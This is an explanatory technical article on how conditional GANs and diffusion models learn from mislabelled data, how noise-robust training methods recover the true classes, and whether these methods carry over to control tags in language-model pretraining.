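# Label-noise corrections from GANs and diffusion models, and whether they can repair control tags in language-model pretraining

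## What are conditional generators, noisy labels and control tags?

A conditional generator is a machine-learning model that produces new examples of a kind the user asks for, such as a picture of a horse or a handwritten 7. Developers train it on labelled examples, and some of the labels are usually wrong. If a shopping website has labelled some jackets "sweater", a generator trained on its pictures will produce some jackets when a user asks for sweaters. Since 2018, image researchers have devised training methods that recover the true classes from such data, mostly using a table of error rates.

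Language models can also take labels. A developer can attach a short marker, called a control tag, to each training document, such as "good" or "bad", and later prompt the model with "good" to get that kind of text. Tagged pretraining means training a language model from the start on text with such tags. A pretraining corpus is too large for people to read, so the tags often come from an automatic classifier, which makes mistakes. Whether the methods that correct label errors in image generators also work for these tags depends on how each kind of generator uses its label and on what kinds of mistakes the labels contain.

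### How three kinds of generator use a label

Researchers built the earliest corrections for generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from G. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, made the arrangement conditional by feeding the label y to both networks. The discriminator now scores a pair, image plus label, so a flawless picture of a horse should still get a low score when it arrives with the label "ship". Training alternates between adjusting D to raise, and G to lower, the quantity

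E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z, y), y))],

where the first average runs over real pairs and the second over generated ones. In the ideal case the process settles when generated pairs of image and label have exactly the same distribution as the pairs in the training data. That joint distribution is what a conditional GAN learns to match.

Conditional GANs use the label in different ways, and the choice matters for the corrections. Mirza and Osindero supplied it to the discriminator as an extra input. Miyato and Koyama (2018), in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, gave each label its own vector v and computed the discriminator's score as v·φ(x) + ψ(φ(x)), where φ(x) is a list of features that the network extracts from the image. The dot product measures how well the image matches the label, and ψ measures how real the image looks, whatever its label. In the auxiliary classifier GAN, or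 AC-GAN, the discriminator does not use the label. Instead, a separate classifier output lowers the generator's loss when it assigns an image to the requested class, which pushes the generator toward images that are easy to classify. When Miyato and Koyama trained an AC-GAN on 1,000 classes, it ended up producing only one image for most of them.

Diffusion models have since become the usual choice for images, and *DELTA* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calls them the de facto framework for high-fidelity generation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Each training step adds random noise at a chosen level t to an image x, which gives a degraded image xₜ. The network receives xₜ, t and the label y, and outputs a direction in which to change the pixels. The training program uses the original image to compute the target for this output, (αₜx − xₜ)/σₜ², where αₜ scales the original and σₜ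 is the standard deviation of the added noise. The loss is the squared difference between the output and the target. Many originals could have produced the same degraded image, so the network minimizes the loss by outputting the average target over all of them, weighted by how likely each original is given xₜ and y. This average is called the conditional score. It equals ∇ log p(xₜ | y), the direction in which degraded images with label y become more probable. A conditional diffusion model learns to match this score at every noise level. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly with the requested label.

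An autoregressive language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the network takes in everything written so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A control tag needs no new machinery, because it can enter as one more token at the front of the document. The probability of a document x with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on is then a product:

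p(x | y) = p(x₁ | y) · p(x₂ | y, x₁) · p(x₃ | y, x₁, x₂) · …

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which each token follows that tag and opening in the corpus. So the language model, too, learns to match the distribution of its data given the label, but it does so by predicting one token at a time, without a discriminator or added noise.

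### How to check that the request was met

Label fidelity is the share of generated samples that belong to the requested class. Researchers measure it with a classifier because sorting thousands of images by hand is tedious. In *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels*, Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018) drew 10,000 labels at random, generated a handwritten digit for each, and counted how often a classifier with 99.2% accuracy on real digits agreed with the requested label. They call the result generator label accuracy. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their classifier reached only 92.3%, so fidelity figures on that dataset may be several points off because of classifier error alone. Kaneko, Ushiku and Harada (2018) report the same kind of measure as "GAN-test" in *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*. To apply it to text, one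 can supply the tag "bad", collect the output and count the toxic documents.

A generator could reach 100% fidelity with one perfect picture per class, so researchers also run the test in reverse, training a classifier on the generated images and testing it on real ones. Kaneko and colleagues call this "GAN-train", and *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a version called the classification accuracy score. The score falls if the generated images show the wrong classes or lack variety.

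The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares whole collections of images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it. One feeds real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier that learned from the ImageNet photo collection, and keeps its internal features instead of its final answers. One then fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of features. If the real features have mean m and covariance matrix C, and the generated ones m′ and C′, then

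FID = ‖m − m′‖² + trace(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½).

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets of features have the same mean and covariance. The formula doesn't use labels, so a generator that produced perfect dogs for the label "cat" and perfect cats for the label "dog" could still have an excellent FID.

Class-wise FID, which Miyato and Koyama call intra FID, closes this gap by comparing generated and real images separately for each class and averaging the results. In their ImageNet experiments, AC-GAN came close to their own design on the Inception Score, an older measure of whether images look recognisable and varied (28.5 against 29.7, higher is better), but did far worse on class-wise FID (260.0 against 103.1, lower is better). The measure needs many real images in every class, however. Kaneko and colleagues did not compute it for CIFAR-100 because they judged 500 images for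 each of its 100 classes too few. Na and colleagues do report it for CIFAR-100, and those figures probably deserve less weight than the ones for CIFAR-10.

### Wrong labels and how to describe them

The clean label of an example, y, is its true class. The noisy label, ỹ, is the class recorded in the dataset, which may be wrong. Whoever trains the generator normally sees only ỹ. In Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing pictures in 14 classes from shopping websites, only 61.54% of the labels are correct. Wu and colleagues name user tags and automated taggers as sources of label errors, and Thekumparampil and colleagues add mistakes by crowdworkers and deliberate sabotage.

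A transition matrix, T, describes the label errors. It has a row for each clean label and a column for each noisy label, and the entry T(i, j) is the probability that an example of class i receives the label j. Each row adds up to 1. With perfect labels, T has 1s along the diagonal and 0s everywhere else.

A single table can describe the errors completely only if every example in a class has the same chance of each labeling error. This assumption is called class-conditional noise, and it means that, given the true class, the noisy label doesn't depend on the example's content, so p(ỹ | y, x) = p(ỹ | y). Kaneko et al., Na et al. and Wu et al. all make this assumption. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error also varies with the content. For example, a toxicity classifier might catch nearly every toxic document full of slurs but miss most of the toxic documents that word their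 insults politely. Its error rates can still be averaged into a matrix, but the average may be wrong for nearly every document.

Image researchers have mostly avoided this difficulty by taking a dataset with trusted labels and flipping some at random, which ensures that the noise is class-conditional. Kaneko and colleagues tested 402 conditions, and 392 of them used artificial noise on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The other ten used Clothing1M. Eight of those included its real label errors, and two trained on a small part of the dataset with clean labels.

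The artificial errors come in two main forms. Symmetric noise spreads them evenly over the classes, while asymmetric noise relabels an example only as a particular similar class, to imitate human mistakes. In the usual CIFAR-10 version, some trucks are labeled as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses, and cats and dogs as each other.

Noise rates from different papers are not always comparable. For symmetric noise, Kaneko and colleagues replace a label with one drawn at random from all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes, a noise rate of 90% therefore leaves 19% of the labels correct. Thekumparampil and colleagues always switch to a different class, so the same rate would leave 10% correct. Every label would then be equally likely for every image, so the labels would carry no information. Asymmetric rates can also overstate the share of wrong labels. In the CIFAR-10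 version, the flips affect only five of the ten classes, so a rate of 40% means that 20% of all labels are wrong.

### An example with tagged documents

Suppose that 90% of the documents in a corpus are acceptable and 10% are toxic. A classifier tags 80% of the toxic documents and 5% of the acceptable ones as "bad", and it tags everything else "good". These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. They give the following T:

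| True class | Tagged "good" | Tagged "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Toxic | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A generator starts from the tag, however, so what matters for its output is the reverse question: given the tag, what is the document likely to be? The answers form the reverse matrix, S, in which each row is a noisy label and each column a clean one. Bayes' rule turns T into S:

S(i, j) = T(j, i) · p(clean label j) / p(noisy label i).

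For example, if 100 of 1,000 documents are toxic, the classifier tags 80 of them "bad" and 20 "good". It tags 45 of the 900 acceptable documents "bad" and 855 "good". Of the 125 documents tagged "bad", 80 (64%) are toxic. Of the 875 tagged "good", 20 (about 2.3%) are toxic.

| Tag | Acceptable | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| "bad" | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The classifier labels 93.5% of the documents correctly, but more than a third of those it tags "bad" are acceptable, because acceptable documents are so numerous that even a 5% error rate among them yields many false alarms. False alarms make up a larger share of the "bad" pile as toxic text becomes rarer. If only 1% of the corpus were toxic, the same classifier with the same T would produce a "bad" pile that was just 14% toxic. We can therefore reuse T on another corpus as long as the documents within each class are similar,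 but we must recalculate S for each mix of toxic and acceptable documents.

In practice nobody knows in advance that 10% of the documents are toxic. Na and colleagues show that T and the tag frequencies, which we can get by counting tags, are enough to calculate this share. Here 12.5% of the documents carry the tag "bad". If p is the toxic share, then 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.125, so p = 0.10. The calculation fails only when the two rows of T are identical, because the tag is then unrelated to the class.

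A language model that matched this corpus perfectly would write acceptable documents 36% of the time when a user supplied "bad", and toxic ones 2.3% of the time when a user supplied "good". A successful correction would reduce both figures to zero, even though the model trained on the same faulty tags. Kaneko and colleagues suggested autoregressive models as a possible next step for their method, but they meant models that generate images. The step is harder for text because a classifier's mistakes are likely to depend on what a document contains, and because a developer may want tags, such as web addresses, that no one can list in a table in advance.

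## What does a generator learn when its labels are wrong?

The language model in the example above reproduces the errors in its tags, and image generators do much the same. Both the data and the training losses contribute to this.

### A noisy class is a mixture of clean ones

Take all the examples that carry the noisy label i and sort them by true class. A share S(i, j) of them belongs to class j. The distribution of the whole pile is therefore

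p(x | ỹ = i) = Σⱼ S(i, j) · p(x | y = j, ỹ = i).

This holds for label errors of any kind. Class-conditional noise allows one more step. If errors strike at random within a class, then the mislabeled members of class j are a fair sample of class j, and we can drop ỹ from the last term:

p(x | ỹ = i) = Σⱼ S(i, j) · p(x | y = j).

Na and colleagues build their analysis on this identity. For the tagged corpus, it is p(x | "bad") = 0.64 · p(x | toxic) + 0.36 · p(x | acceptable). Each sample comes entirely from one class, so a generator that has learned such a mixture for the label "cat" draws some ordinary cats and some ordinary dogs, but no hybrids of the two.

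When errors depend on content, only the first formula holds. Acceptable documents would still make up 36% of those labeled "bad", but they wouldn't be typical acceptable documents. They might be mostly crime novels and war reporting, and the model would then write those when a user asked for "bad".

### Why ordinary training copies the mixture

Suppose 60% of the training pictures labeled "ship" show ships and the rest show other things, including frogs. If a conditional GAN's generator produced only ships for that label, the discriminator could learn that any frog labeled "ship" came from the training data. The generator can remove this clue only by producing frogs for "ship" as often as they appear under that label in the dataset.

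The formal argument runs the same way. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x, ỹ) = p_data(x, ỹ) / (p_data(x, ỹ) + p_gen(x, ỹ)),

and the generator reaches its optimum only when the two distributions are equal, which makes D equal to 1/2 everywhere. Nothing in this argument requires the labels to be right. Thekumparampil and colleagues call an ordinary conditional GAN trained on noisy labels a "biased GAN" for this reason.

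A diffusion model also learns a mixture of correctly and wrongly labeled images, because the average target it learns to output covers every image that carries the label. The network therefore learns the score for the noisy label, ∇ log p(xₜ | ỹ), instead of the score for the true label, ∇ log p(xₜ | y). Na and colleagues prove this by showing that the training loss equals, up to a constant, the squared distance between the network's output and the conditional score of the labeled dataset, whatever labels that dataset has. A language model learns to match the text found behind each tag, so it learns the mixture too.

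These results assume unlimited data and networks large enough to reach the optimum. Real networks could do better than the mixture if they failed to learn the errors, or do worse than it if the errors disrupted training.

### What uncorrected GANs produce

Thekumparampil and colleagues trained ordinary conditional GANs on MNIST handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 after reassigning some of the labels evenly among the other classes.

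| Correct labels | Label fidelity, digits | Label fidelity, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.4% | 75.1% | 8.13 |
| 80% | 76.5% | 50.7% | 7.91 |
| 60% | 57.0% | 34.0% | 7.75 |
| 40% | 37.5% | 14.8% | 7.68 |
| 20% | 19.2% | 11.7% | 7.60 |

On digits, label fidelity stays within four percentage points of label accuracy at every noise level they tried, as the mixture identity predicts. (The paper's text puts the biased GAN's accuracy at about 1 − α. Since α is the share of correct labels, this must be a slip for α, and the paper's appendix figures agree.)

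The CIFAR-10 results look worse than the identity predicts. Noise doesn't explain the whole gap, because even with clean training labels the classifier assigned the requested class to only 75.1% of the generated images. But a generator of that quality should still reach about 46% with 60% correct labels and about 32% with 40% correct labels if it matched the mixture. The actual figures were 34.0% and 14.8%, against 10% for guessing. The Inception Score hardly fell, so the pictures were probably still recognizable. My best guess is that the generator's output came to depend on the label even less than the faulty data warranted.

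Kaneko and colleagues trained classifiers on the output of their GANs and correlated the resulting GAN-train scores with the noise rate. For conditional GANs under symmetric noise, the correlation averaged −0.989 across four architectures. For AC-GAN it was −0.846. These correlations measure how straight each decline is, not how steep, but the scores themselves show that AC-GAN resists symmetric noise better. As the noise rate rose from 10% to 70%, one conditional GAN's score fell from 79.5% to 28.5%, while the score of an AC-GAN with a different base architecture fell only from 78.1% to 67.9%. At 90% noise, the AC-GAN's score dropped to 34.5%. Under asymmetric noise, AC-GAN lost its advantage, and its correlation was −0.976.

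Kaneko and colleagues explain the difference by memorization. Neural networks can fit even random labels, but they tend to learn simple patterns first. Under symmetric noise, an image of a frog can carry any label, so the errors form no simple pattern and AC-GAN's classifier mostly learns the true classes. Under asymmetric noise, the classifier easily learns the errors because they are regular, with cats labeled as dogs and trucks as automobiles. A conditional GAN has no such classifier and tends to fit whatever labels it receives. Kaneko and colleagues also measured how far the generated images were from the real images carrying each noisy label, and the distances supported this account.

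Memorization may not be the whole explanation. AC-GAN favors images that are easy to classify, which should push its generator toward the most common true class among the images with each label, instead of the full mixture. Under symmetric noise, that class is the one the label names. But when cats and dogs swap labels 70% of the time, the pictures labeled "cat" are 30% cats and 70% dogs. As expected, AC-GAN exaggerated the majority, producing 13.4% cats and 83.9% dogs for the label "cat". A conditional GAN stayed closer to the mixture, with 35.6% cats and 55.9% dogs.

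The real label errors in Clothing1M did similar harm. An AC-GAN trained on 50,000 correctly labeled pictures had a GAN-train score of 56.6%. When trained on a million pictures with their original noisy labels, it scored 49.5%, even though FID improved from 6.8 to 4.4. The extra data made the generated pictures more realistic overall, but they matched their classes less well.

### Why overall quality scores miss the damage

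The same split between overall quality and class accuracy appears in diffusion models. Na and colleagues report these results for ordinary training on CIFAR-10:

| Noise | Wrong labels | FID | Class-wise FID | Classification accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.92 | 10.23 | 77.7% |
| Symmetric, 20% | 20% | 2.00 | 16.21 | 66.8% |
| Symmetric, 40% | 40% | 2.07 | 30.45 | 47.2% |
| Asymmetric, 20% | 10% | 2.02 | 11.97 | 72.7% |
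| Asymmetric, 40% | 20% | 2.23 | 15.18 | 69.0% |

With 40% symmetric noise, class-wise FID nearly triples, while ordinary FID rises by 0.15. Class-wise quality falls by similar amounts in the two settings where 20% of the labels are wrong, so the share of wrong labels seems to matter more here than their pattern.

Ordinary FID barely moves because wrong labels don't change which images are in the dataset. If we request each label as often as it occurs in the training data, the pooled output of a model that has learned the mixtures perfectly is

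Σᵢ p(ỹ = i) · p(x | ỹ = i) = p(x),

which is the distribution of all the training images. The errors only move images from one label to another, and FID ignores labels. In practice noise can also cost some quality. In the experiments of Kaneko and colleagues, the FID of one conditional GAN rose from 11.0 to 14.8 as symmetric noise went from 10% to 90%, perhaps because ambiguous labels disturb training. Its class-wise FID rose far more, from 26.8 to 85.9.

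Class-wise FID is not very sensitive to rare label errors. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the average features of the images with each label shift toward those of the other classes by an amount proportional to ε. FID squares that shift, so doubling the noise should roughly quadruple the increase in FID. In the table, 20% symmetric noise adds 6.0 points and 40% adds 20.2, or 3.4 times as much. By the same rule, 5% noise would add only about 0.4 points, although one image in 20 would show the wrong class. Measuring label fidelity directly is a better way to detect a small share of label errors.

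### Can a few wrong labels help?

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* that a little label noise improves diffusion models. They trained more than 50 models on either ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, or CC3M, a collection of captioned images from the web. They corrupted ImageNet by switching labels to random classes, and CC3M by swapping captions between pairs of images. The main experiments corrupted 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10, 15 or 20% of the labels or captions. The researchers then generated 50,000 images from each model and compared them with real ones.

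Slight corruption, defined as up to 7.5%, lowered FID and raised the Inception Score for both kinds of model, and it made the images more varied. With more corruption, almost all the measures first improved and then got worse, though some were still better than with clean data. The benefit also appeared in two other model designs, with errors confined to certain classes, and with captions that GPT-4 had altered. It persisted when the researchers fine-tuned the models to follow outlines and other spatial guides.

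Most of this is compatible with the damage the other studies found. FID, the Inception Score and the diversity measures don't measure whether an image belongs to the requested class, and the main evaluation included no measure of class accuracy. The noise levels also differ, since Na and colleagues' main experiments start at 20%, where Chen and colleagues had already seen the gains fade. In Thekumparampil and colleagues' experiments on digits, switching 10% of the labels cut label fidelity from 99.4% to 87.3%.

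The caption results are harder to set aside. Chen and colleagues measured how well each image matched its caption, using a score from the image-and-text model CLIP, and slight corruption improved that too. One possible reason is that they used classifier-free guidance, a common technique that strengthens the effect of the label. At each step, the program runs the network with and without the label and extrapolates from the second output toward and past the first:

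output = without label + s · (with label − without label), where s is greater than 1.

In the ideal case, guidance samples images in proportion to p(x | ỹ) · [p(x | ỹ) / p(x)]^(s − 1), so images that are rarer under the label than in the whole dataset become even rarer in the output. Suppose that 5% of ImageNet's labels switch to random classes. Each wrong class then makes up about 0.005% of the images labeled "goldfish", but 0.1% of the dataset. With s = 2, the wrong classes' total share of the "goldfish" output would drop from 5% to about three in a million. Real guidance only approximates this formula, but it could plausibly hide most of the effect of slight, evenly spread errors. It would not help if the largest group of images under a label belongs to the wrong class.

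Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the benefit. They assume that each class has a Gaussian distribution and that the network is linear within each class. Let m and C be the mean and covariance of the n training examples in a class. With clean labels, the model generates samples from a Gaussian with exactly that mean and covariance, including whatever quirks the training sample happens to have. They then add random noise of size γ to the vector that represents the label. The model now generates from a Gaussian with

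mean m / (1 + γ²) and covariance C + (γ² / (1 + γ²)) · ‖m‖² · I,

where I is the identity matrix. The new distribution is wider in every direction, so the samples are more varied. If γ is small enough, at most on the order of 1/√n, the distribution is also closer on average to the true one.

This argument doesn't cover wrong labels, though. Every example still trains the part of the network for its true class, and the mean moves toward zero, not toward the means of other classes. The theorem therefore supports the idea that some randomness in the label can prevent overfitting, but it doesn't show how switched labels affect label fidelity. The improvement it guarantees also shrinks as n grows, because larger classes require a smaller γ.

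Chen and colleagues turned the same idea into a training method that leaves the labels unchanged and adds fresh random noise to their vectors at every step. On ImageNet, this lowered one model's FID from 9.44 to 6.91, and it gave a lower FID than the fixed label errors they compared it with. A developer can therefore get the gains in quality and variety without putting wrong labels in the data.

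## How do robust GANs recover the true classes?

A conditional GAN trains its generator to produce image-label pairs that match the real ones. If some of the real labels are wrong, an ordinary generator learns to copy the errors by sometimes producing an image of the wrong class for the label it receives. The robust versions keep the faulty training data but add the same kind of errors to the labels of the generated images before comparing them with the real pairs. The generator can then match the real pairs only by producing images that truly belong to the class it was given.

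The idea comes from *AmbientGAN*, in which Bora, Price and Dimakis (2018) trained GANs on damaged images, such as faces in which each pixel had a 95% chance of being blank. The generator produced whole faces, a program blanked their pixels at the same rate, and the discriminator compared the results with the damaged originals. A large collection of damaged faces can determine what the undamaged collection looks like, even though nobody can restore a single face from 5% of its pixels. Bora and colleagues proved that if only one distribution of originals could have led to the observed data, an optimal generator reproduces that distribution. The method works only if we know how the damage happens, because the program has to imitate it.

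### Corrupting the request

For wrong labels, the damage to imitate is the transition matrix T. Thekumparampil and colleagues call their version RCGAN and Kaneko and colleagues call theirs rcGAN, but the central device is the same. At each training step, the program draws a clean label y, with each class as frequent as it really is, and the generator makes an image for it. The program then draws a noisy label ỹ from row y of T and hands the discriminator the image with ỹ instead of y. The discriminator compares this pair with real images and their recorded labels. The two networks train on

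E[log D(x, ỹ)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z, y), ỹ))].

The only change from an ordinary conditional GAN is that the last ỹ replaces y. After training, the user requests a class, and no label noise is applied to it.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of ships and frogs, and 20% of each carry the other's label. The real pictures labeled "ship" are then 80% ships. If a generator copies this mixture, it draws ships for 80% of "ship" requests and 20% of "frog" requests. After the program corrupts the generator's labels at the same 20% rate, 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 68% of its "ship" pictures are ships. The discriminator can use the gap between 68% and 80% to tell generated pictures from real ones. If the generator draws only ships for "ship" and only frogs for "frog", its share after corruption is exactly 80%, and the gap disappears.

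The general proof is short. As in any GAN, the generator reaches its optimum when the generated pairs that the discriminator receives have the same distribution as the real ones. Under class-conditional noise, each of these noisy distributions is a sum over clean labels, so for every image x and noisy label ỹ

Σ_y T(y, ỹ) · p_gen(x, y) = Σ_y T(y, ỹ) · p_data(x, y).

For a fixed x, we collect p(x, y) for all the classes into a column of numbers, P_gen for the generator and P_data for the clean data. The equations then become TᵀP_gen = TᵀP_data, where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns exchanged. If T has an inverse, multiplying both sides by the inverse of Tᵀ gives P_gen = P_data, so the generator has matched the clean distribution without any clean labels. If T has no inverse, several clean distributions lead to the same noisy one, and no method can tell them apart using only the noisy pairs.

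The correct label doesn't have to be the most likely one under T. Kaneko and colleagues swapped the labels of cats and dogs 70% of the time, and their rcGAN, which used the true T, still produced 75.9% cats and 13.0% dogs when asked for cats. The uncorrected GAN produced mostly dogs.

### Correcting the classifier instead

In an AC-GAN, a separate classifier links images to classes, so the discriminator uses no labels that noise could corrupt. Kaneko and colleagues therefore put the correction in the classifier and call the result rAC-GAN. The method comes from *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016), which introduced it as forward correction for image and text classifiers.

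The classifier C outputs a probability for each clean class. The program passes these through T to predict the noisy label and computes the loss from that prediction:

loss = −log Σ_y T(y, ỹ) · C(y | x).

If C gives a picture a 100% probability of being a ship, the prediction in the example above is 80% "ship" and 20% "frog". Those are the label frequencies for ships in the data, so C can keep its probability at 100% even though a fifth of ships are labeled "frog". Patrini and colleagues proved that when T has an inverse, the same classifier minimizes this loss on noisy data and the ordinary loss on clean data. The generator then trains on −log C(y | G(z, y)), which rewards it for images that C assigns to the requested class.

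In the same experiment with cats and dogs, rAC-GAN produced cats 84.8% of the time when given the label "cat", compared with 13.4% for the uncorrected AC-GAN. But the proof covers only the classifier, so it doesn't show that the generator matches the full variety of each class. Training also still favors easily classified images, a problem Miyato and Koyama described. That was one reason for developing rcGAN, which has no classifier.

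Toner and Storkey (2023) later showed, in *Label Noise*, that forward correction can also overfit a finite dataset, even when T is exactly right. Take two classes that are easy to tell apart, with 40% of the labels flipped. The best possible classifier can't predict which labels are wrong, so its average loss is 0.673. A classifier that memorizes every recorded label and predicts it with certainty has a loss of only −log 0.6 = 0.511. Memorizing therefore still lowers the loss, though less than without the correction, where the loss would fall to zero. Toner and Storkey use the average noise rate to estimate the lowest loss possible without memorizing labels, and reverse the training whenever a batch's loss drops below that estimate. This made their classifiers considerably more robust. They did not test GANs, but rAC-GAN trains its classifier with the same forward-corrected loss.

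### How noise magnifies mistakes

Real training never reaches the optimum, so it matters how far a small remaining mismatch in the noisy pairs can throw off the clean ones. Thekumparampil and colleagues answer this with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of image–label pairs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. They prove that

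noisy distance ≤ clean distance ≤ ‖T⁻¹‖∞ · noisy distance.

‖T⁻¹‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of T⁻¹. The factor appears because recovering the clean distribution means multiplying by T⁻¹, which also multiplies any leftover mismatch.

For m classes with label accuracy α and errors spread evenly over the other classes, each wrong label has probability β = (1 − α)/(m − 1). As long as α is greater than β, the factor works out to

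‖T⁻¹‖∞ = (1 + (m − 2)β) / (α − β).

With ten classes, the factor is about 2.4 when 60% of the labels are correct, 7.3 at 30% and 64 at 12.5%. If training brings the noisy distance down to 0.01, the clean distance is at most 0.024 with 60% of labels correct, but it could be as high as 0.64 with 12.5% correct, which is a very weak guarantee. When only 10% are correct, the factor is infinite.

Thekumparampil and colleagues constructed pairs of distributions that reach each end of the bound, so it can't be improved in general. But the bound describes the worst case, and a particular generator may do much better.

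They also prove a version for finite datasets, in which the same factor multiplies the sampling error. The number of examples needed to guarantee a given sampling error grows roughly with the inverse square of that error, so the same guarantee would need about 700 times as much data at 12.5% label accuracy as at 60%.

### Why the form of the discriminator matters

The first bound assumes a discriminator that can compute any function. An actual network can't, so the generator only has to remove the differences that this network can detect.

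Corrupted labels make this limit more serious. An image x of class y reaches the discriminator with label ỹ with probability T(y, ỹ), so its average score is Σ T(y, ỹ) · D(x, ỹ), a weighted average of its scores under the different labels. To detect a given difference between the clean distributions, the discriminator must be able to apply T⁻¹ to its scores, so that averaging them gives the scores that would detect the difference with clean labels. Thekumparampil and colleagues show that for some families of discriminators that can't do this, the distance between the noisy distributions can be close to zero while the distance between the clean ones stays large.

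The projection discriminator can easily undo the blend. It scores a pair as v·φ(x) + ψ(φ(x)), with a separate vector v for each label. Blending or unblending the scores replaces each label's vector with a weighted sum of all the labels' vectors and leaves ψ unchanged, because ψ doesn't involve the label. The result is therefore another projection discriminator. If the vectors' entries are limited in size, the bound with ‖T⁻¹‖∞ holds for this design too, now measured by the differences that the discriminator can detect.

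Thekumparampil and colleagues compared RCGAN on handwritten digits with a standard AmbientGAN, which corrupted the labels in the same way but had no projection discriminator. RCGAN's label fidelity was 99.4% whether 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels were wrong, while AmbientGAN's was 94.0%, 90.2% and 85.7% at those noise levels. They attribute the gap mainly to training in small batches, where the proportions of labels in a real batch and a generated batch often differ by chance. AmbientGAN's performance dropped sharply when the proportions differed, but the projection discriminator was not sensitive to the difference.

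RCGAN can also use a classifier h to guard against swapped classes. In early trials, the generator sometimes consistently produced the wrong class for a label, such as frogs for "ship". Before GAN training starts, h learns to predict the noisy labels of real images. The generator's loss then includes an extra term, λ · loss(h(G(z, y)), y), which grows when h assigns the generated image to a class other than the requested one. This helps only if the most common label for each class is the correct one. If cats and dogs had their labels swapped 70% of the time, the extra term would push the generator to produce cats for "dog" and dogs for "cat".

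A swap can't be the optimum when T is known, because it would change the noisy pairs. But if the program must also learn T, a swapped generator and a correspondingly swapped T produce the same noisy pairs as the correct solution, so something else has to rule the swap out. In their experiments, Thekumparampil and colleagues set λ to 0 when T was known and to 1 when it was unknown, so the RCGAN results here don't depend on the safeguard.

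### Backward correction and its instability

One could also leave the generator's labels clean and correct the loss on the real data, which Patrini and colleagues call backward correction. It multiplies the vector of losses for all possible labels by T⁻¹, so that the result equals the clean loss on average. In theory this is a stronger guarantee than forward correction's, because it holds for every model and not just the best one. In their experiments with classifiers, though, forward correction did better.

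Thekumparampil and colleagues built a GAN on this principle and called it the "unbiased GAN". Its discriminator sees each real image with every possible label, and the training program weights the results:

E[Σ_y T⁻¹(ỹ, y) · log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z, y), y))].

Some of the weights are negative. With ten classes and 60% correct labels, each image counts 1.72 times under its recorded label and −0.08 times under each of the other nine. With 30% correct labels the weights are 4.15 and −0.35, and with 12.5% they are 32.5 and −3.5. The weights for each image always add up to 1, and over enough data the contributions of the wrong labels cancel. But a single batch contains only a few examples, so the large positive and negative terms can change the direction of the network's updates from one step to the next. Also, log D goes to negative infinity as D approaches zero, so a discriminator that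 memorizes the training images could raise its objective without limit by giving the negatively weighted pairs scores near zero.

RCGAN's proof uses T⁻¹, but training never computes it. High noise therefore weakens the guarantee without putting huge numbers into the loss.

### Results when the error rates are known

The table shows label fidelity in Thekumparampil and colleagues' experiments, next to the factor from the bound. The RCGAN+y variant also feeds the label into the discriminator's first layer.

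| Correct labels | ‖T⁻¹‖∞ | RCGAN, digits | RCGAN+y, digits | Unbiased GAN, digits | RCGAN, CIFAR-10 | Unbiased GAN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 72.4% | 60.0% |
| 60% | 2.4 | 99.4% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 40% | 4.6 | 98.3% | 97.6% | 20.0% | 44.3% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 7.3 | 97.8% | 98.5% | 10.0% | – | – |
| 20% | 15.4 | 44.0% | 98.7% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
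| 12.5% | 64 | 11.0% | 90.5% | 10.0% | – | – |

On digits, the unbiased GAN does slightly better than RCGAN while most labels are correct, but drops sharply to chance as label noise increases. On CIFAR-10, it fails at lower noise levels. Its Inception Score is 6 with 80% correct labels and 4 with 60%, compared with about 8 for RCGAN, and its images are unusable at high noise.

RCGAN recovers most of the lost fidelity on CIFAR-10 when at least 60% of the labels are correct. Its score of 70.0% with noisy labels is close to its ceiling, since the same design reaches only 75.1% with clean labels. When 40% of the labels are correct, RCGAN still scores far above the uncorrected GAN's 14.8%, but when only 20% are correct, it does no better than the uncorrected GAN.

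With only 20% correct labels, RCGAN+y reaches 98.7% on digits, while RCGAN reaches 44.0% from the same kind of data, so lost information doesn't explain RCGAN's collapse. Thekumparampil and colleagues suspect that the projection discriminator, where the label enters only at the last layer, is too simple to detect the faint differences that remain under heavy noise. But RCGAN+y is harder to train. When at least 40% of the labels were correct, they had to start with extra artificial noise, which lowered label accuracy to 30%, and then remove it gradually.

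A trained generator can also correct the dataset's labels. For each training image, one tries every label in turn, searching for the random input that makes the generator reproduce the image most closely, and keeps the label that gave the best match. On 500 digits, 70% of them mislabeled, this procedure with RCGAN cut the share of wrong labels to 9.6%. Even when the GAN had trained on clean data, the procedure got 6.9% of the labels wrong, so it would add errors to a dataset that started with a lower error rate.

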